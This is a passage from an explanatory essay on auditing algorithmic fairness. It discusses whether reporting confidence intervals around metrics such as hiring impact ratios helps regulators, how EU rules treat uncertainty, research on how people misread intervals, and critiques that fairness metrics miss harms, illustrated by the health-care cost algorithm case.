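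The same paper suggests combining measures of security, accuracy, fairness and explainability into a single score, for which statistical tests can provide "objective thresholds". This is too optimistic, because a test can show whether a score is above a threshold, but someone still has to decide how much unfairness is acceptable and how often the test may be wrong. Jafta and colleagues cite the paper approvingly, but they compare a single fairness score to the average temperature in a hospital, which can look normal while half the patients are freezing and the rest have a fever.

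#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats certain systems as high-risk, including some that assess people's creditworthiness. According to Jafta and colleagues, providers of these systems must use data-governance practices that identify, prevent and reduce bias. Fan and Wang write that the Act's risk-management duties include estimating and evaluating risks throughout a system's life.

Neither of these duties requires a provider to publish an interval around a fairness metric. A provider could estimate a risk without saying how uncertain the estimate is. Jafta and colleagues conclude that the Act, like New York's law, offers little guidance on how to judge the evidence.

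#### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act's annual audits of large platforms and search engines are closer to the compliance framing. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. "Positive with comments" means the platform complies but the auditor has remarks or suggested improvements. It does not mean the result was inconclusive. EU Reporter describes the aim as a "clear opinion" on compliance, with mandatory templates to make reports comparable.

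The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), include an article on the "reasonable level of assurance" an audit should provide. In financial auditing, this phrase means a high but not absolute level of confidence. It describes how sure the auditor should be, but doesn't give readers a number for working out how wrong the opinion might be. The rules therefore seem to require a confident verdict but not a published interval.

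#### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring companies to report uncertainty. It covers severe risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, so it will rarely apply to an ordinary hiring tool. It is also voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Companies can use it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act.

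A company that signs the code agrees to estimate the probability and severity of each risk. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a word such as "moderate". The company also has to explain to the EU's AI Office any uncertainties about how people will use the model and integrate it into other systems. The code mentions statistical significance and power only as examples of how a company might show that its tests are rigorous, so a company could follow the code without reporting any confidence intervals.

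The code is stricter about how uncertainty affects the decision. When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin, similar to a guard band in measurement, that reflects the limits of its tests and the chance that its safeguards will fail. The company may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, so uncertainty is a reason to delay the release rather than enforcement.

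However, the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable and chooses the size of the margin. It must justify both to the AI Office, but a company in a hurry still has an incentive to choose a small margin. In the protocol by Jafta and colleagues, the regulator would make the equivalent choice before seeing the results.

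## Do people read an interval differently from a pass-fail verdict?

With 2,000 applicants in each group, the hiring tool's impact ratio has an interval from 0.79 to 0.90. One reader may conclude that the tool probably selects women at 79% to 90% of the men's rate. Another may notice only that the interval includes 0.80, which treats it as a pass-fail test, and so learn little more than they would from a verdict. In experiments, many trained researchers read intervals as pass-fail tests.

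### Turning intervals back into tests

*Confidence intervals permit, but do not guarantee, better inference than statistical significance* (Coulson, Healey and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of researchers who had published articles in psychology, neuroscience or medicine. The survey described two fictitious trials of an insomnia treatment. The Simms trial found an advantage of 3.61, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 6.61. The Collins trial found an advantage of 2.23, with an interval from −1.41 to 5.87. Only the Simms result is statistically significant, but the intervals overlap heavily, and together the trials give strong evidence that the treatment works.

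About half of the 330 respondents saw intervals, and the rest saw p-values. They rated how consistent the trials were on a scale from 1 to 7, where a good answer was 6 or 7. The average rating was 4.49 with intervals and 4.05 with p-values, so the format made only a small difference.

How people thought about the intervals mattered more. Among those who saw intervals, 95% of the people who did not mention significance testing in their comments described the trials as similar, compared with 40% of those who did mention it. The emails with intervals did not refer to significance, but 44% of the comments on them did. A follow-up survey of 50 academic psychologists found a similar split.

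This is only a correlation, and some people may have decided that the trials conflicted before citing significance as the reason. Fewer than one in six authors gave a usable reply, though those who did may have been more confident with statistics than the rest.

Readers of audits could easily make the same mistake. Suppose two employers use the hiring tool and both get a ratio of 0.84, the first with 2,000 applicants in each group and the second with 10,000. A reader who checks only whether each interval includes 0.80 will call the first audit inconclusive and the second compliant, and may think the tool is fairer at the second employer.

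People seem less likely to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of no effect when they see an interval instead of a significance test. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In Fiona Fidler's research on Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw an interval. This may be the most important result for audits, because people can easily take a small audit that finds no violation as proof that a tool is fair.

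The review also covers a 2012 experiment by Rink Hoekstra and others, in which 66 PhD students made fewer errors with intervals than with significance tests. However, their confidence more often dropped suddenly near the usual cut-off when they read intervals.

### What happened when journals required intervals

As a medical journal editor, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman told authors to report confidence intervals instead of p-values. In *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think* (2004), Fidler, Thomason and colleagues examined 594 articles in the *American Journal of Public Health* and 110 in *Epidemiology*. They found that the instruction largely worked, but that very few articles referred to the intervals when discussing their results.

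Later checks in other fields found that researchers often treat intervals as pass-fail tests. *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance* covers articles in a veterinary journal from 1997 to 2017. Of the discussion sections that reported intervals, 61% treated at least some of them as significance tests. The research-methods blog Data Colada checked ten psychology papers that used software which reports intervals instead of p-values. All ten used the intervals only to give a yes-or-no answer. One concluded there was no effect because its interval included zero, even though the interval also included large effects.

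A regulator that requires intervals should therefore expect auditors to print them, but not necessarily to use them when explaining the results.

### The drop in confidence at the cut-off

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, showed that a cut-off can strongly affect trained readers. They gave researchers a summary of a study in which one group of patients lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and the other 7.5, and asked which group had lived longer. The two averages answer the question, but researchers were more likely to get it wrong when the p-value was above 0.05. McShane and Gal (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, reported similar problems among statisticians.

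One version of the summary had a p-value of 0.27. The hiring tool's gap has almost the same p-value, about 0.26, when there are 100 applicants in each group. A reader who made the researchers' mistake would deny that the tool selected fewer women than men in that audit, although it selected 42 women and 50 men.

Lytsy and colleagues think some of these answers may have been reasonable. If the patients had been randomly assigned to different drugs, a respondent might have thought the question was about whether one drug worked better, and a p-value is relevant to that. This objection is weaker for the versions of the question with instructions to speak only of the patients in the study.

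The effect was also weaker, but still present, when researchers made a hypothetical choice instead of judging the evidence, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *a weapon of math destruction* (2017). Undergraduates without statistical training made fewer of these errors than researchers did.

Graphs can reduce the problem, but the most common kind may make it worse. In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020), Helske, Helske and colleagues showed 113 researchers the results of imaginary drug trials and asked how confident they were that the drug had an effect. The researchers answered on a slider, represented in the table as a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how far their average confidence fell when the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.06, a trivial change in the evidence. In another experiment, 37 researchers compared two groups, each with its own interval.

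| Display | Drop when comparing one result with zero | Drop when comparing two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the interval and p-value | 19 points | Not tested |
| Ordinary interval plot | 23 points | 7 points |
| Bar that fades beyond the 95% limits | 10 points | 1 point |
| Fading shape that is widest at the estimate | 13 points | 1 point |

The ordinary plot did worst in both experiments, even though it did not show a p-value. The drop was much larger when people compared a result with a fixed number. Helske and colleagues caution that this difference could be due to the small sample in the experiment with two groups. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for audits that compare an impact ratio with a fixed number, 0.80.

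The true effect may be larger than these figures, because Helske and colleagues explained each display to the participants and recruited some of them through a group whose members had argued against all-or-nothing interpretations.

### Misunderstanding the 95%

Even people who read an interval as a range often misunderstand what the 95% means. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues told 120 researchers and 442 students about an experiment with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and asked them to judge six statements about it. All six were false, but researchers accepted an average of 3.45 of them, and first-year students, who had not yet studied the subject, accepted 3.51.

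Miller and Ulrich (2015) argued that respondents might have understood the survey's statements differently from how the researchers intended. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) defended their conclusion in a reply titled *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that the survey's design may have produced the result. They repeated the survey with two added statements they considered correct, but about 50% to 80% of first-year students still accepted each of the original false statements. Lytsy and colleagues dispute that both added statements are correct.

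One of the false statements was that there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.1 and 0.4. That describes a credible interval rather than a confidence interval. The mistake would often do little harm in an audit, because the hiring tool's credible and confidence intervals are almost the same even with 100 applicants in each group.

A more harmful mistake is to believe that 95% of future estimates will fall inside the current interval. Lytsy and colleagues report that many researchers believe this, but the true figure is about 83%. So if the hiring tool stays the same and next year's audit is the same size, the new ratio will fall outside this year's interval about one time in six, and an employer could easily mistake that for a change in the tool.

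### Do ranges make people trust a figure less?

An agency might worry that publishing an interval will make the public distrust the audit. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

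Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In an experiment about migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they did not react differently to the uncertainty.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some participants also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly reduced trust in the figure but not in its source, while a vague caveat reduced trust in both. An auditor should therefore publish the interval instead of writing that the results are "subject to uncertainty".

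People can trust a figure without using the range around it. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, participants' ratings of how uncertain the figure was barely changed. Participants had no context for judging whether a range was wide. Job applicants would also lack that context when reading an impact ratio, so auditors should explain in words what the interval rules out.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. The article said that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and one version added a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers of that version considered the figure slightly more uncertain but trusted it just as much. The range included the old rate of 3.8%, so the rise might not have been real. The researchers did not ask whether readers had noticed this.

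### How much of this applies to regulators?

A limited search found no experiment in which auditors, regulators, managers or jurors saw fairness results with and without intervals. One of the closest studies, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), showed online participants tables of an algorithm's error rates for different demographic groups. It varied whether the error rates were similar, but not whether they came with intervals. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured how accurately and confidently people made parole decisions with help from an AI system, but it tested explanations rather than intervals.

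The findings about researchers apply only partly to regulators. A researcher who wants to know how well a treatment works loses information by checking only whether an interval includes zero, but a regulator with a legal threshold has to check which side of that threshold the interval is on. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, also treats summarizing research and making decisions as separate tasks. Lytsy and colleagues describe a similar practice in medicine, where reviewers compare an interval with the smallest effect that matters to patients. They call it "visual testing" and want a statistical society to issue guidance on it.

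In *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017), McShane, Gal and colleagues argue that switching to confidence intervals does not solve the problems with significance testing. Regulators still have to make yes-or-no decisions, but they can use the size of the disparity to decide which cases to take first and how large a penalty to impose.

The cut-off effect probably applies to audits too, and may be stronger if the law sets the threshold. Jurors and managers without statistical training may care less about a p-value of 0.05, but telling them about the four-fifths rule gives them another cut-off. The findings on trust probably apply to job applicants who read a published audit, but are little help in predicting how an employer facing a fine would react, because the employer has a strong reason to argue that a wide interval makes the whole audit unreliable.

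Regulators could also ask for a single cautious figure. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority) defines a conservative estimate as one that has coverage decision-makers consider adequate. Coverage here means the probability that the truth is less harmful than the estimate. For the hiring tool with 2,000 applicants in each group, a regulator who wanted 95% coverage would see a ratio of about 0.79. This is simpler than an interval, but it leaves out the best estimate of 0.84.

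#### The missing experiment

To find out what format works best, researchers could give regulators' staff, auditors and hiring managers the same audits in different formats:

| Format | What participants would see for the audit of 2,000 applicants in each group |
|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.84 |
| Verdict | Meets the four-fifths rule |
| Interval | 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Interval and verdict | The same interval, and "inconclusive at 0.80" |

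Each participant would decide whether to clear the tool, investigate it or ask for more data, and then estimate how many fewer women it would select than if it selected them at the men's rate. Some audits would have intervals ending just above 0.80 and others just below, to measure the cut-off effect. The researchers would tell half the participants that 0.80 was a legal limit and the other half that it was only a guideline. If the researchers simulated the tools, they would know the true ratios and could calculate how much harm each decision caused.

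The experiment would need about 800 people, 200 per format, to have an 80% chance of detecting half the improvement that Fidler found in students. With an improvement of that size, intervals would reduce the share of people who mistake weak evidence for proof of fairness from 39% to 26%. Few regulators have 800 staff who read audits, so each participant would probably have to judge several audits.

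## Does reporting intervals reduce reliance on fairness metrics?

In discussing BAFA's limitations, Hartmann and colleagues write that a fairness metric is only a proxy for real-world harm. A model can have tight bounds and satisfy the metric, but still do substantial harm that the metric doesn't measure. For this reason, they suggest that auditing from an uncertainty perspective, rather than a testing or compliance one, "could be a step towards less reliance on technical fairness metrics".

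The claim is worded cautiously, and the experiments do not test it. They measured queries, errors and how often the intervals were right, but not how anyone used the results. The reasoning also has a gap, because if a model with tight bounds can still do harm, that problem affects audits that report uncertainty as much as audits that report a verdict. Whether intervals reduce reliance depends on what "reliance" means, and the paper doesn't define it.

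### Three kinds of reliance

People can rely too heavily on the hiring tool's impact ratio in at least three ways:

| Reliance on | Example | What an interval changes |
|---|---|---|
| A single figure | Treating 0.84 as the tool's true ratio | Readers can see how different the true ratio could be |
| A threshold | Treating 0.80 as the line between fair and unfair | The auditor can leave out the verdict, but anyone can compare the interval with 0.80 |
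| The metric as a stand-in for harm or legality | Treating a ratio above 0.80 as proof that the tool is lawful or harmless | Nothing, because the interval is about the same metric |

Intervals reduce reliance on a single figure. A reader who sees an estimate of 0.84 with an interval of 0.62 to 1.14 has no good reason to treat 0.84 as an established fact about the tool. Reporting could also improve a lot. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of variability.

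Reporting intervals has a weaker effect on the use of thresholds. An auditor can publish an interval without a verdict, but Hartmann and colleagues themselves suggest comparing the interval with a regulatory standard afterward, and many trained readers do so unprompted. Auditors can also apply thresholds where they have no legal basis. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the hiring service of Barcelona's public employment agency and used 0.80 as a benchmark for adverse impact, while noting that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent number.

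That audit also shows how a p-value can make a threshold result look better supported than it is. Among jobs with mid-range salaries, the impact ratio for women was 0.786, which the audit reports as adverse impact with a p-value below 0.001. But the p-value comes from a test of whether men and women had equal chances, so it is strong evidence that they did not, but little evidence about whether the true ratio is below 0.80.

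Wilson and colleagues point out that no empirical evidence shows that 0.80 represents unfairness better than 0.70 or 0.90. They distinguish this uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about the world, from random variation between samples. A confidence interval reflects only the random variation. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the hiring tool's interval is entirely above 0.80, but the auditor still doesn't know whether 0.80 is the right threshold.

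A compliance proxy is a metric that people treat as a stand-in for legality or harmlessness. Hartmann and colleagues' claim is weakest for people relying on a metric in this way, because intervals do not make it a better proxy. They also seem most worried about this kind of reliance, since their argument starts from harms that the metric does not capture.

### The case for intervals

Intervals could still help indirectly, for example by preventing unearned passes. An employer whose tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women could advertise a pass as proof of fairness, but it would be much harder to advertise an interval from 0.50 to 0.97 for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's.

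Intervals also show which groups have too little data for a precise estimate. In Barcelona, the agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but only 285 candidates were non-binary. A regulator who knows that a group's estimate is imprecise has a reason to interview its members or look at their complaints.

When an interval is inconclusive, other evidence can inform the decision. A regulator who can't tell whether the hiring tool's ratio is above 0.80 might ask whether the tool predicts job performance, or whether rejected applicants can appeal. BAFA could help auditors find this evidence. As future work, Hartmann and colleagues suggest studying which comments the method selects, such as those in a particular dialect, to guide qualitative review.

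However, these benefits depend on the interval being wide, and BAFA is designed to narrow it more cheaply. If uncertainty leads people to look beyond the metric, reducing it gives them less reason to do so. Hartmann and colleagues could reply that cheaper audits let auditors check more groups and languages with the same budget. That would make audits more thorough, but auditors would still rely on fairness metrics.

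A regulator may also respond to a wide interval by asking for more data, one of the four options in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* More data of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not show whether the auditor had chosen a good metric.

### The case against

An interval depends on the choice of metric as much as a single figure does, and reasonable metrics can disagree. Suppose a filter checks 100 comments about each of two groups for hate speech:

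| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 50 | 20 |
| Comments the filter flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged comments that are hateful | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Share of hateful comments the filter catches | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The filter treats the groups equally on two metrics, but someone who writes a harmless comment about group A is four times as likely to have it flagged. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a more general result, Alexandra Chouldechova's proof that a system cannot satisfy several common fairness metrics at once when the underlying rates differ between groups, except under narrow conditions.

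With 100,000 comments about each group, an auditor could estimate all three gaps to within about a point. If one of the gaps were zero, a company could then publish only that one, with a narrow interval. Hartmann and colleagues warn that companies might audit only the metrics on which they do well, and reporting uncertainty does not prevent this.

A precise range may also make people trust a poorly chosen metric more, because "the gap is between −0.6 and 0.6 points" sounds more scientific than "the filter passed". This is plausible but untested, since the experiments on how people read ranges did not examine whether a narrow range makes them think the metric measures the right thing.

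Auditors can partly address both problems by describing the interval properly. Hartmann and colleagues say that their bounds apply only to the audited metric, under the audit's assumptions and at one point in time. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* recommends stating the exact quantity and population next to the interval, and reporting each group's true and false positive rates as well as the comparison between groups. Such a report on the filter would show the 20% and the 5%.

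Auditors still have good reason to use fairness metrics. According to *Access Denied*, even simple ones can push people to clarify what they mean by fairness and can reveal disparities that inform policy. Metrics sometimes lead to improvements too. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that companies improved their commercial face analysis systems after an audit publicly reported the disparities.

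### A precise answer to the wrong question

The best-known example of a misleading metric comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered many of the others.

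The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, although it was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for need because care for sicker people generally costs more, and insurers already have data on costs.

The researchers had records on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They checked whether the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score had the same outcomes on average. The answer depended on the outcome:

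| Outcome for patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

The algorithm predicted cost with almost no bias, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were.

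The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An interval would not have revealed this problem to an auditor who looked only at costs. The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. A sample that large would give a very narrow interval around a small difference in cost, making the algorithm look more clearly fair. A pass-fail test of the cost difference, with a small tolerance, would have been just as misleading.

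Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by applying the same kind of metric to a better outcome. When they and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as white patients fell by 84%. So the example supports choosing metrics carefully and giving auditors the data to do so. Without the medical records, the researchers could not have compared the patients' health.

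#### Biased answers in hiring

Hiring audits can have a similar problem when they compare a tool's decisions with supposedly correct ones. If past managers unfairly rejected older applicants, a tool that copies those decisions will look accurate.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study by Sariola and others that used data from an experiment on age discrimination. The researchers adjusted the data so that each age group had the same rate of positive outcomes, and the resulting models looked unbiased on conventional metrics. When they corrected for bias in the labels, they still found a disparity of 10 percentage points. An interval around the conventional metric would have been centered on the wrong value.

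Biases can also cancel out. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a model can favor a group on one feature and penalize it on another, and still select the group at the usual rate. For example, a tool that rejects women with career breaks too often could still have an impact ratio of 1 if it accepts other women too often.

Similarly, the Barcelona audit found that men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes overall, but women aged 46 to 55 had an impact ratio of 0.77. The data also contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. With about 497,000 entries, the interval for the overall comparison between men and women would be very narrow, but it would not reveal this absence because selection rates only cover people who enter the process. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas sells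 audits, noticed the missing age group by comparing the candidates with official labor statistics.

### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Some critics think a better choice of metric would not solve the problem. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness belongs to a whole decision-making system, including the organization that runs it and the people it affects. On this view, an algorithm alone can't be fair or unfair, and its statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

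Kentucky illustrates Narayanan's point. After the state introduced risk scores for deciding who should stay in jail before trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. An auditor who examined only the scores could not have predicted the gap, however precise the estimates were.

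Narayanan also objects to the field's focus on discrimination, which is about how a system treats people relative to each other. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, it might still be unjust to jail people for crimes they have not committed, or to use scores that they cannot understand or challenge.

In hiring, the main concern is that many tools may not work. Narayanan cites a video interview tool that gave a candidate much higher scores when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scores people almost at random can easily pass a bias audit, but it wastes applicants' time and makes their chances depend on a machine's score. Employers mostly use such tools for lower-paid jobs, so most of the burden falls on poorer people, which an audit of a single tool would also not show.

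If Narayanan is right, an interval is often a more precise estimate of something that matters little. That seems too strong for the health-care algorithm, where a statistical property of the scores affected who got extra care. Changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the disparity in the scores without reforming the hospitals. Narayanan accepts that a few cases fit this pattern, including a résumé screener that Amazon scrapped because of gender bias, and credits the fairness movement with the pressure that led to the fixes.

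*Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook Narayanan co-wrote, takes a more moderate view of metrics. It describes them as "at best diagnostics" that can warn of discrimination in the wider system, not constraints to satisfy. This is probably the most charitable way to read Hartmann and colleagues' claim. An auditor could use an interval to decide what to investigate next, as a doctor does with a worrying blood test. But the auditor has to choose to use it that way, since an employer can present the same interval as certification that its system is fair.

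### Auditing power as well as fairness

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, propose that audits also examine who controls a system and its goals. They describe the health-care algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They also worry about what they call bias laundering, in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and an audit then makes that choice look neutral, even if the auditors are honest.

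Their power test has four questions:

| Question | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective, what the alternatives were, and why any proxy represents the real goal |
| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data and model, and whether the institution can switch providers |
| Who benefits, and who bears the errors? | Whether savings for the institution create delays, paperwork or appeals for other people |
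| Who can contest the decision? | Whether people can correct their data, reach a responsible person and get a timely remedy |

Ragnedda and Ruiu agree with the objection that auditors should check systems, not decide policy, but reply that a system's objective is already a policy choice. The auditor would make this choice visible, identify who is responsible for it, and leave the decision to legislators, regulators and courts. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the test to existing impact assessments instead of creating a new agency, and focus on systems that affect things like jobs, health care and welfare.

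The proposal addresses what intervals leave out, but it overstates how much its first question would have helped in the health-care case. According to the proposal, the question would have made it impossible to treat the difference between cost and need as a minor modeling choice. But the manufacturer could have given a respectable answer, because predicting costs was standard across the industry, including at nonprofit hospitals and government agencies, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they did it. The question might have made someone suspicious, but showing that Black patients were sicker still required data on their health.

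### What affected people can add

Hartmann and colleagues recommend combining metrics with qualitative research, stakeholder engagement and users' experiences. The evidence that this uncovers additional harms is encouraging but limited.

For *Queering the Audits* (2026), Pranav, Valentine and colleagues held a 90-minute workshop in which 16 queer people examined four types of AI system. The group discussing content moderation pointed out that creators learn to censor themselves because they expect a filter to remove their posts. An audit of the filter's decisions could not detect this, because the creators never submit those posts. Another group noted that a chatbot for queer youth could discourage them from seeking professional help, but might be the safest option for those without supportive therapists nearby.

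The workshop does not show that such audits find problems that technical ones miss. Pranav and colleagues did not compare the two, and they acknowledge that the harms participants raised match those already in the literature. The participants also had backgrounds in AI, spent only 30 minutes analyzing their system, and discussed general scenarios instead of real products.

Other research gives somewhat more direct support. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) cites several studies in which users found problems that expert auditors had missed. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) gives the example of stereotypes about non-Western cultures, but argues that current methods can still miss harms that arise as people interact with personalized systems.

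Testimony also has weaknesses as evidence. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* notes that participants can reason from mistaken folk theories about how a system works, and that they often disagree. A few interviews can show that a harm exists, but not how common it is. An auditor who hears that a hiring tool penalizes career breaks still needs to compare applicants with and without them, and an interval would be useful for that comparison.

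Interviews can also help auditors choose what to measure. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), researchers interviewed 40 job seekers, recruiters and others involved with a hiring system, mainly in Denmark. They matched the interviewees' concerns to fairness metrics. One of the main results was a metric that compares groups only among people who are similar in relevant ways. The researchers had not yet used it to measure the system's recommendations.

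Asking people to pick a metric directly is riskier. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers on a dashboard designed for people without technical training, and they did not always understand the metrics. The study recommends building short comprehension checks into such tools, because users' confidence does not reliably indicate whether they have understood.
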